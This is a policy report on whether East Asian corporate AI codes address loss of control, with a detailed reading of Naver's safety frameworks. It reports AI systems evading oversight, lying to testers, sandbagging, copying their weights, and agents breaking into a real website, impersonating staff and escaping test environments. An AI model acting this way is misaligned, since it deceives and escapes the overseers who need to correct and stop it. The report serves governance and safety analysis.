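# How Korean, Japanese and Chinese corporate AI codes treat loss of control

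## What loss of control means and which documents are compared

Corporate AI codes are public documents in which companies describe how they intend to build and use artificial intelligence. Large technology companies in South Korea, Japan and China publish them, typically listing principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Whether these codes contain little or nothing about it, as is commonly believed, depends a good deal on what one counts as loss of control and which documents one reads.

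### The definition and its neighbours

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for situations in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of task, as the models behind chatbots do. The definition is a sensible standard for East Asian companies because people from the region took part in the report. China, Japan and South Korea all have nominees on its advisory panel, and its industry reviewers include the Korean companies Naver and LG AI Research, but no Japanese or Chinese company. From here on, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control and there is no clear way to regain it.

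Other bodies draw the line elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It sets no condition about whether they can get that ability back. The evaluator Apollo Research went through 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios out of them for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It sorted the scenarios by severity and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun) and arrived at three bands:

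- Deviation is harm too small to count as a national-level event in US government risk assessment.
- Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is human extinction.

Bengio and colleagues' definition covers roughly the upper two bands. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that control could be impossible to regain even if humanity survives, for example in a dystopia that lasts indefinitely.

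These differences affect how we read company documents. A promise to keep a working off switch is directly relevant to the EU definition but hardly relevant to Apollo's strict band. Almost nothing in any corporate code addresses loss of control in the strictest sense.

Loss of control is distinct from three related ideas. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example by building a weapon, and the system does what they want. Bengio and colleagues treat misuse as a separate category of risk but allow for an overlap, since someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that such control is wrong. This report treats a company text about such a case as being about loss of control if people lose the ability to stop the system, whoever started it.

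Malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control, because Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That fault is serious, but a hospital that notices it can switch the tool off. Most provisions on "safety" and "reliability" in company codes concern faults of this kind.

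Language about human oversight is the hardest to separate from language about loss of control. When a company promises that people will supervise its AI and answer for its decisions, it is describing how it will organise work while the system responds to human control. The company is assuming that the system will comply when a person intervenes. Loss of control is the case where that assumption is false, so a document that never mentions this possibility has not addressed the risk, even if it often uses the word "control".

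People might also give up control passively, by relying on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer do without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this passive kind in its definition, while Bengio and colleagues set it aside and focus on systems that actively undermine control. Oversight clauses in corporate codes address the passive kind at least slightly, so they get a little credit for it on the scale below.

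### Signs of it

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. An AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and someone must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. The last condition matters even for companies that don't train a leading model, because they still decide what permissions an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) receives on their networks.

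Four behaviours count as signs of loss of control: a model resists shutdown, deceives testers, copies itself, or gains access that nobody gave it. Researchers have seen versions of all four, mostly in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it when researchers confronted them. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. On the evidence up to late 2025, however, models could not reliably complete practical steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks.

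The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported a more recent case of unauthorised access in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), which describes an experiment by the safety research company Trajectory Labs. The researchers asked agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model for the official answers to mathematics questions that did not exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, for administrator passwords and test logs. Some posed as Epoch AI staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed, looked up the real site's address and reconnected to it. The instructions encouraged persistence, so the behaviour was provoked, but nobody had authorised the agents to break in. When one of their addresses was blocked, they switched to another.

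Researchers disagree about how close such signs come to actual loss of control. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. They also reported wide disagreement among experts, some of whom find extinction plausible while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* likewise treats the findings as evidence about component capabilities rather than about full loss of control.

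That September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, went further in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which assessed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what developers or users intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. People halted the incident, so it does not meet the definition used here. It comes closer to meeting the panel's own definition, which concerns only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that systems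 will stay controllable.

### Five kinds of text

An ethics code is a company's statement of principles for its AI. It binds the company to very little, because the wording is usually too general for anyone to show a breach and the company can rewrite it at will. A code can still have some effect inside the firm if managers attach a review procedure to it.

Voluntary commitments are promises that several companies make together in public, with no penalty beyond embarrassment for ignoring them. The two that matter most for the region are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments) and the AI Safety Commitments that China's AI Industry Alliance announced in December 2024, with 17 companies signing. All signatories to a set of commitments share the same text, so one company cannot quietly edit it, and outsiders can compare what each has done.

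In a frontier safety framework, a company names severe risks from its most capable models, describes how it tests for them and states what follows if a model crosses a limit. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and Naver has a framework too. These frameworks are the most specific promises that companies make about their own conduct, but they are legally binding only where a law requires a company to have one and follow it. That is starting to happen in a few places. Apollo Research points out that loss of control appears in both California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU code of practice.

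Government guidance sets out what a state expects but is not law, so a company can usually decline to follow it. Declining is riskier when the same state also licenses or buys the company's products. Guidance from a ministry can therefore have more influence in practice than its legal status suggests.

Of the five, only a statute can compel a company, with penalties if it refuses, and it can do so only within its own definitions. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places special safety duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Models below that threshold are exempt from those duties, regardless of their capabilities.

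### A company document that names the risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published by its laboratory Google DeepMind, is an example of what a company can put in writing. It is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stated safeguards. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, includes a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its own deployment and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

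Google then commits to periodically assessing the remaining risk, both from risky uses inside the company and from releases to the public. If the internal risk is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Two higher thresholds concern AI that speeds up or fully automates AI research. For those, Google also requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level, and recommends much stronger protection against theft of the model.

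The promise has gaps. The test of acceptable risk applies to releases and high-risk internal use but not to further development, so Google can keep training a model that has crossed the threshold. Google's own governance bodies decide what is acceptable, and Google reserves the right to change its approach. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* broadly welcomes the update but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Even so, readers can learn from the document which risks Google fears, how it looks for them and what it will do about them, which is more than an ethics code offers.

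### The reading scale

Because the documents differ so much, this report compares them by giving each a level from 0 to 3. The scale is this report's own, and no institute or government uses it.

- Level 0: the text has no mention of loss of control, of its signs or of human oversight.
- Level 1: there is general wording on human oversight, such as a promise that people will supervise AI or make the final decision.
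- Level 2: loss of control, or at least one of the four signs, appears by name or in an unmistakable description.
- Level 3: on top of that there is a test for it, a threshold, or a response that somebody is required to carry out.

Google's framework is at Level 3. A framework with detailed tests for biological weapons but nothing on systems that escape control would be at Level 0 or 1, because the tests concern misuse. Level 2 is deliberately easy to reach and requires only a single sentence about AI that resists being switched off. This gives companies the benefit of the doubt, so if a code is found not to address loss of control, the finding is harder to dismiss as the result of a narrow definition.

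The levels grade only wording, not how strongly a document constrains a company or how dangerous an event is. A Level 3 framework that its owner can withdraw at any time may constrain a company less than a Level 2 statute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also has numbered levels, but those grade warning signs, up to a Level 5 at which corrective measures no longer work.

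### What such a reading can miss

A finding that a company does not mention loss of control applies only to the texts and versions examined. Companies keep internal rules that outsiders never see, and they revise their public ones. Google, for example, has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the September 2025 version extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The previous version had only an exploratory approach to such models. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, stopped treating misalignment as exploratory and set out how Google decides whether the risk is acceptable.

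Searching for the phrase "loss of control" is not enough either, because it would miss version 3.1 of the framework. The phrase appears nowhere in that document, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which applies the framework to a particular model, has a chapter with that title.

The problem is worse for East Asian documents because their English versions may be abridged or loosely translated. A reader has to search the originals for the terms used in each language: 통제 상실 (*tongje sangsil*) in Korean, 制御不能 (*seigyo funō*) in Japanese and 失控 (*shīkòng*) in Chinese. Each has variants, such as 통제 불능 in Korean and 制御喪失 in Japanese, and a writer may describe the idea without using any of them.

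Finding the word 失控 in a document needs as much care as not finding it, because 失控 is an everyday word for anything that gets out of hand, from a car to a crowd. The IT之家 headline applies it to the test at Trajectory Labs, where the agents did go out of bounds but the researchers could still change the set-up.

The same headline contains 安全 (*ānquán*), which means both "safety" and "security". Either translation would fit the test it describes, in which agents attacked a website. A Chinese company's promise of AI *ānquán* may therefore concern hackers and data leaks, or the behaviour of the model itself, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text. The word is translated as "security" in the name of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, but as "safety" in the title of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework.

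## Four views of why the codes say so little about it

People in East Asia often argue about how real the risk of loss of control is, who should slow down and who gets to write the rules, and these arguments have grown louder since September 2026. They seldom mention corporate ethics codes. The four views below apply those arguments to the codes. The people named here hold at least some of the premises, but the step from those premises to a verdict on a company's code is usually an inference. All four views also assume that the codes leave the risk out, which can be confirmed only by reading each company's texts.

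### A severe risk that nobody has to deal with

Some of China's best-known scientists describe the danger of losing control of AI as bluntly as researchers in California do. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. In a March 2024 interview with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, Zeng said it would see humans as humans see ants. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Both are among the leaders of CnAISDA, which serves as China's AI safety institute.

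These statements come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a US non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, selected them to show that China is willing to coordinate, so they are weak evidence of how common such opinions are. They do refute the popular claim that nobody in China talks about AI doom. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made that claim in September 2026, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026). Zeng has talked about AI doom publicly for years, and signed two of the best-known open letters on the subject in 2023.

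What might be called the responsibility view starts from warnings like these and applies them to companies:

1. Loss of control could be catastrophic, and nobody yet knows how to rule it out for very capable systems.
2. Whether it happens depends heavily on what developers do as they train, test and release a model.
3. People in a company are more likely to deal with a risk if some document makes them answerable for it.
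4. The codes make nobody answerable for this one.

The conclusion is that a severe risk has no owner in the organisations best placed to reduce it.

Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. Much of that happens inside the company, possibly before any regulator has seen the model. Suppose an engineer notices during testing that an agent has switched off its own activity log. If the company's code covers only fairness, privacy and transparency, the engineer has no clause to cite and no designated person to tell, and nothing in the code requires the release to stop.

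Companies can also know about a problem without promising to act on it. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, mentions a recent paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The paper shows awareness at the top of the company, but as research it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

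The weak point of this view is that the scientists' warnings don't bear closely on company codes. Zeng's remarks concern superintelligence, and few companies with an ethics code are building anything like it. The remedies these scientists propose are mostly international. Xue Lan, a colleague of Zeng and Yao in the CnAISDA leadership, complained in April 2026 that existing agreements on AI between countries are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Someone who shares all of Xue's worries could still think a company's code is the wrong place to address them.

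These scientists are also all Chinese. Kim Myung-joo, head of Korea's AI Safety Institute, has called for more capacity to evaluate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but his stated reason is Korea's influence over international rules, which fits a different view. The responsibility view is therefore better supported for Chinese companies than for Korean or Japanese ones.

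### Companies behind the frontier

On 17 September 2026, at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, reporters asked the company's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, about the calls from leading US developers to slow down. Xu replied that US providers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese providers cannot (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). He said Chinese developers may therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks", but added that development and risk management have to be in balance.

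Xu was not talking about ethics codes, but the remark gives the capability view its main premise:

1. Loss of control can arise only from models with certain abilities, such as getting around the people and software that watch them.
2. Many companies in the region don't have such models, or mainly run services such as search, shopping and chat.
3. A code is useful when it covers harms that the company can observe and do something about.

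On this view, a code that leaves out loss of control is proportionate, at least for now. If a company's model can barely handle tasks such as booking a train ticket, a promise to halt it if it tries to escape adds nothing of substance to the code. The promise might even do some harm if it took staff time away from privacy breaches and wrong medical answers, which hurt users today. Naver's move to a service-centred framework fits this view.

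Xu's company, Huawei, stands to gain if Chinese developers speed up, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that advanced AI needs, although Xu also said that it already cannot make enough to meet demand. But people without that commercial interest share Xu's premise. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, sets Xu's remark beside one by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who said that progress is faster and closer to the frontier in the United States, so people in US labs "may see more dangerous things". But Thorbecke reports that Qian has also argued that China is further along in recursive self-improvement (AI that advances its own capabilities) than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in other terms.

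In Huawei's own record of the session, published later and summarised by IT之家, Xu also said that most Chinese models are open, so their progress is relatively transparent, and that the Chinese market may have a weaker sense of AI risk than the American one. Not "feeling" a risk could therefore mean either that Chinese models are too weak to be dangerous or that their developers have not noticed the danger. The second reading is a problem for the capability view, because a company that never tests whether its models deceive their testers will probably not find out if they do, and may then take the lack of findings as proof that it does not need to test.

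Some evidence supports the less comfortable reading. In August 2026, a month before Xu spoke, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke attributes the finding to the US-based Frontier Security and says that the model exploited a loophole during cybersecurity testing. Getting out of a test environment is one of the signs to look for, though it is far from loss of control, since people could still stop the model.

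Releasing a model's weights also makes it riskier to delay writing rules. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify and redistribute the model with little oversight, and the company cannot recall it. A company that plans to write its rules when the risk becomes noticeable may notice the risk only after the release.

The argument is stronger for a company that trains no large models, because it can do little about how a model came to behave as it does. Its code could still include a sentence on what agents may access on its network, without implying that the company develops frontier models.

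### A task for the state

Another possibility, the state view, is that the codes leave out loss of control because governments should name and manage that risk, while company codes deal with harm to users. This view is the hardest of the four to attribute, because nobody named in this section states the division of labour outright. Officials and critics of the industry state only parts of it.

One view is that if an AI system escaped everyone's control, it would mostly harm people who had never been the company's customers, and no single company could organise the response. Only a state can compel all companies to prepare. People who hold this view also believe that states have begun to manage the risk, so they conclude that an ethics code loses little by keeping to fairness, privacy and similar topics.

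Chinese officials have talked about keeping AI under human control since at least July 2023. MIRI records that Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that month that regulation must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping has since made human control of AI a theme of his speeches. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the idea also appears in Chinese rules: a government-guided safety framework described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, and joint guidelines of May 2026 list "operational loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents.

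But not every official statement about AI *ānquán* supports this view. In September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security out of concern that US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. That concern is mainly about what other countries' models could do to China, and has little to do with whether Chinese developers can stop their own models.

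Critics outside Asia also distrust corporate self-regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself and argues that Amodei's warnings are a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. Karpf argues that technology develops wherever the money is, and that regulation can change where the money is. His subject is the United States, but the reasoning applies equally to a voluntary code in Seoul or Tokyo, because a company can change its principles when its interests change.

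The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports two analysts' differing views on whether states could handle a loss of control. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia thinks Beijing's central authority over infrastructure and business may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, cautions that neither government appears ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

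The larger difficulty with this view is that the state mostly acts through companies. China's May 2026 guidelines require the developers of agents to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour, which a ministry cannot do for them. So public rules on loss of control may give companies more reason to write down who does what, though an internal procedure might serve as well as a public code. The view also fails wherever a country's rules exempt a company's models or leave compliance optional.

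### An agenda that suits the leaders

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a three-step proposal to slow the development of the most capable models. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei listed losing control of AI systems among the main risks, and wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

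Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and much of the Chinese response was about that. On Sunday the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that on Monday the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo's alternative was the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington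 wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan objects that the ministry was answering one executive's blog as if it were official US policy.

The rivalry view generalises from this quarrel:

1. The companies with the most capable models largely decide which risks count as frontier risks and how to test for them.
2. They benefit if the resulting standards slow their competitors or are too expensive for them to meet.
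3. Calls to take loss of control seriously have come together with calls to hold China back.

Companies outside the leading group therefore have good reason not to copy that risk list into their own documents.

Supporters of this view can find some of Anthropic's motives in print. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Karpf, who has no stake in China's position, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

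The suspicion also exists inside Chinese laboratories. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everybody, and writes, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." He does not think the technology is overhyped, and expects AI to match him within a year at his speciality, low-level code that makes models run fast. He fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves. A rule that slows everyone except the leaders could make that more likely.

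Korean reporting makes a milder version of this complaint, without the accusation of bad faith. *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article whose title means roughly "AI safety too is an exclusive league in which those who own the technology make the rules", was prompted by a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a joint standards body. It argues that a country that cannot find and measure the risks of the newest models has no technical evidence to bring when others draft the tests. Kim Myung-joo told the reporter that Korea must quickly acquire frontier technology and evaluation skills so that it joins the discussion of restrictions instead of ending up subject to them. The complaint is a reason to reject the leaders' plan in Beijing, but in Seoul it is a reason to catch up with them, which would presumably mean more testing for frontier risks.

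The rivalry view has two problems as an explanation of the codes. First, a company that published its code before September 2026 was not reacting to Amodei's essay, although it may have had similar suspicions earlier. Second, loss of control is not an idea imported from America. The Chinese framework of 2024 described AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, two years before the essay. Guo objected to fearmongering and confrontation but did not deny the risk, so a company could agree with him entirely and still put a shutdown clause in its code.

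### Which of them go together

The four views conflict less than they appear to, partly because they address different questions. The capability and rivalry views propose causes of the omission, while the state view is a defence of it. The responsibility view is about the consequences, and could be correct whatever the cause. For example, a company may have left the risk out because its models were weak when it wrote the code, and nobody may be responsible for that risk even now that the models are stronger.

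Several people worry about the risk but also distrust those who warn of it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should build trust to "address the existential risks of AI". In September 2026 Xiao reminded readers of the *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen (2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*) that governance must not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages", and also that rivalry could leave the major powers without basic safeguards. These positions are consistent, because a warning can be true and still serve the interests of the person who gives it.

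The Chinese government's position is similarly mixed. It rejected Amodei's plan in the same week that it published a third version of its safety framework, with new material on agents and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner said there is "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and Beijing. The News International gives his affiliation as "Concordia University", which is probably an error for Concordia AI.

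The extreme form of the rivalry view, that the risk is an invention to hold China back, is incompatible with the capability view, because Xu suggests that US developers perceive a real risk. The moderate form, that the danger is real but the proposed rules are self-serving, is broadly compatible with it.

The capability and state views are also hard to reconcile. If Chinese models are too weak for loss of control to be worth a paragraph in a company's code, it is odd that regulators have already written rules about it. Even if regulators should look further ahead than companies do, developers also have reason to look ahead, because most expect their next model to be much more capable than the last.

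The responsibility and state views conflict most sharply, because they disagree on the factual question of whether anyone already has the duty to prevent loss of control. The answer may well differ between Korea, Japan and China.

### What the disagreement turns on

Five questions separate the views, and evidence can settle most of them at least in part.

- Do the codes really omit the risk? If they turn out to cover it, perhaps in voluntary commitments or in wording that a search for the usual terms would miss, then there is little to explain and all four views lose their subject. Partial coverage would be informative too. If companies with strong models mention loss of control and service companies don't, that favours the capability view. If willingness to mention it follows relations with Washington instead, the rivalry view gains.

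- Do public rules fill the gap? The state view stands or falls on this. It is not enough for a government document to contain the phrase. Somebody must have a duty under it, and the duty must reach the companies in question.

- Are the models capable enough? Xu said "maybe", and a good deal has to rest on that word if the omission is to count as proportionate. By some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones, according to Castillo and Chan. What matters here, though, is a narrower set of abilities, such as deceiving testers and getting out of controlled environments, and general benchmarks are a poor guide to those.

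- Do written promises change conduct? The responsibility view depends on it most. If companies behave the same with or without a clause, adding one would achieve little beyond better public relations, and critics should spend their effort on law or on outside testing. If written thresholds do lead companies to delay or change releases, the omission has a real cost.

- Does the gap harm cooperation? The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged the two governments to use their September 2026 dialogue to share their concerns about loss of control. According to Thorbecke, the Trump–Xi summit that month produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which helps only after something has gone wrong; Thorbecke would like companies and researchers to exchange information directly. That would be easier if they had all written down what they test for. On the other hand, shared documents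 may not be the main obstacle. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks, from Beijing's side, what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing. A better-drafted ethics code would not answer that.

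## What Korean companies' codes say

In June 2024 Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search portal, published a safety framework that named loss of control as a risk, defined it and set a schedule for checking models for it. The framework's successor, published in July 2026, does not mention loss of control. There is less evidence about the other large Korean companies, and the most interesting of it concerns LG.

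### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver's first AI document was a conventional ethics code. Its five principles, from 2021 and still on Naver's AI safety page, cover human-centred values, diversity, explanation, safety, and privacy and data security. The closest they come to human oversight is a promise to "continuously follow and improve our AI", which reaches Level 1 on the reading scale only if scored generously.

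Naver published its *AI Safety Framework* (ASF) on 17 June 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Naver sorted public worries about AI into two categories, "loss of control" and "misuse", and gave each its own procedure. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as using a system against its purpose, for example to develop biochemical weapons.

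Naver's definition of loss of control has a much higher threshold than the one used here. If an AI agent copied itself to servers around the world and nobody could remove it, that would be loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, but it's not obvious that it would severely disempower the human species, as Naver requires. Naver's definition also excludes the automation that current AI makes possible. A team that checked a 2024 chatbot against this standard could hardly have found anything.

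Naver's Korean text (2024) is more reserved than the English one. In English, Naver writes that it takes the risk seriously and looks "for signs of alarm". In Korean, it writes that the risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, but that some people think it could arise once systems are advanced enough, and that these concerns make it worth keeping under review. An English reader could easily conclude that Naver shares the fear, while a Korean reader would probably conclude that Naver is responding to other people's. The Korean term is 통제력 상실 (*tongjeryeok sangsil*), which a search for the shorter 통제 상실 would miss.

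Naver called its procedure for loss of control the AI Risk Assessment Scale. The scale has three technological levels: "hyperscale" AI, meaning very large systems; "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable that exist or soon will; and "future" AI. Naver planned to assess frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Performance usually grows with size, so the amount of computation used in training could serve as a rough measure of performance.

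The sixfold trigger would almost never matter for a model that improves gradually, because performance would have to rise sixfold within a quarter, a rate of about 1,300-fold a year. The trigger makes more sense for sudden jumps, such as when a company replaces its model with one trained on ten times as much computation. But if the increase is measured by computation, the trigger would miss a model that became better at deceiving testers through a little extra training. Naver set no schedule for future AI, the level at which the risk as Naver defined it is most likely to arise, and left that to be decided once the capabilities of such systems become clear.

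The bigger gap is that Naver did not state what the assessors would look for, what result would worry them, or how the company would respond. No finding under the scale requires anyone to stop developing a model, or even to delay its release.

The words "Do not deploy" do appear in the framework, but only in the matrix for misuse. That matrix crosses a system's purpose (general or special) with its need for safety guardrails (low or high):

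- Naver releases a general-purpose system with a low need and monitors it afterwards.
- A general-purpose system with a high need has to wait until additional measures have reduced the risk.
- Only authorised users get a special-purpose system with a low need.
- Naver does not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need.

In 2024 Naver had a stopping rule for AI that could help make biochemical weapons, but none for AI that people could no longer control. Naver's press release of the same day described the scale as a way to "evaluate and control" the risk, but the framework only provides for evaluating it.

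Naver's framework did set out how AI risks could reach the board. A cross-departmental body called the Future AI Center discussed the risks of AI systems, a risk management working group chose which to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. Someone who holds the responsibility view should count that in Naver's favour, since an engineer would at least have known where to raise a concern.

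Naver's 2024 framework is at Level 3, the same level as Google's, because it names the risk and schedules an assessment of it. It is about the weakest text that could earn that level, since unlike Google's, it doesn't describe which model abilities would be a concern or what the company will do if a model has them.

Two months later, Naver used the phrase more loosely. In a blog post of 19 August 2024, *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, it listed three types of risk: technological limitations, misuse and loss of control. It described the passive kind of loss of control, which it said could happen because people "vest too much power in the hands of AI" or leave decisions to it altogether.

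The same post describes red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to test it. Naver's testers probed its main model, HyperCLOVA X, in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement. Naver had also held a public red-teaming challenge in April 2024. Its seven themes included disinformation, cyberattacks and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), but not loss of control. These exercises mostly examine what a model writes when provoked. A test for loss of control would have to examine what a model does when it has tools, access and some reason to avoid being stopped, and Naver described no such test.

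### Version 2.0

*NAVER ASF 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, calls the 2024 framework "ASF Beta" and describes it as a way of managing the risks of frontier models. It says its new classification builds on "the misuse risks defined in" Beta, but doesn't mention Beta's other category, loss of control. It also drops the quarterly assessment, the sixfold trigger, and the division into hyperscale, frontier and future AI.

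Naver instead uses a table of nine cells, which crosses three groups with three things it wants to protect for them. The groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem", which presumably means the sellers, advertisers and others who depend on Naver's services. The things to be protected are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Naver gives no examples for the cells, but a shopping agent that ordered the wrong refrigerator would fall under users and economic value, and a search answer that led somebody to take a dangerous dose of a medicine would fall under users and physical safety.

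The table sorts harms by who suffers them and what they lose, not by cause, so it is very broad. If an agent escaped its operators' control and shut down a hospital's computers, the harm would fall under society and physical safety. A hospital system crash caused by a typing error would go in the same cell, though the two call for quite different precautions. A reviewer who works through the nine cells will think about who could get hurt, but none of the cells covers whether the system can be relied on to stop when told to.

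Naver then uses an impact matrix to decide how much care a service needs. It first checks whether the service falls in a "special domain", which Naver defines as the areas where Korea's AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI. If it does and the expected impact is high, Naver assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating the service's safety afterwards. For special-domain services with a low impact, and for general services with a broad range of uses, Naver sets up suitable safety measures in advance. For general services with a narrow scope and a low impact, it also takes some measures in advance but mostly relies on fixing problems after launch.

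Naver adopted only part of the law's scheme in this matrix. Version 2.0 has no counterpart to the Act's duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. Naver decides how closely to examine a service based on its field of use and reach. The matrix does not consider the underlying model's abilities, which matter most for loss of control.

Two cells of Naver's 2024 matrix kept a product off the market, one of them until it was safer. The new matrix has no such cell, and this change affects more than loss of control. Naver writes that it uses its evaluations to determine whether a service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't say that it will hold back a service that fails. It probably would in practice, at least in a bad case, but the new text no longer commits it to doing so. The example of biochemical weapons is also gone.

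Oversight, by contrast, is better organised than before. Version 2.0 has three layers:

1. The teams that run Naver's services, and develop its models, carry out the framework.
2. The AI Safety Center, a dedicated unit that Naver created in March 2026 under its chief responsibility officer, guides and trains them while keeping its independence. The risk management working group is in this layer too.
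3. The board's risk management committee makes the final decisions.

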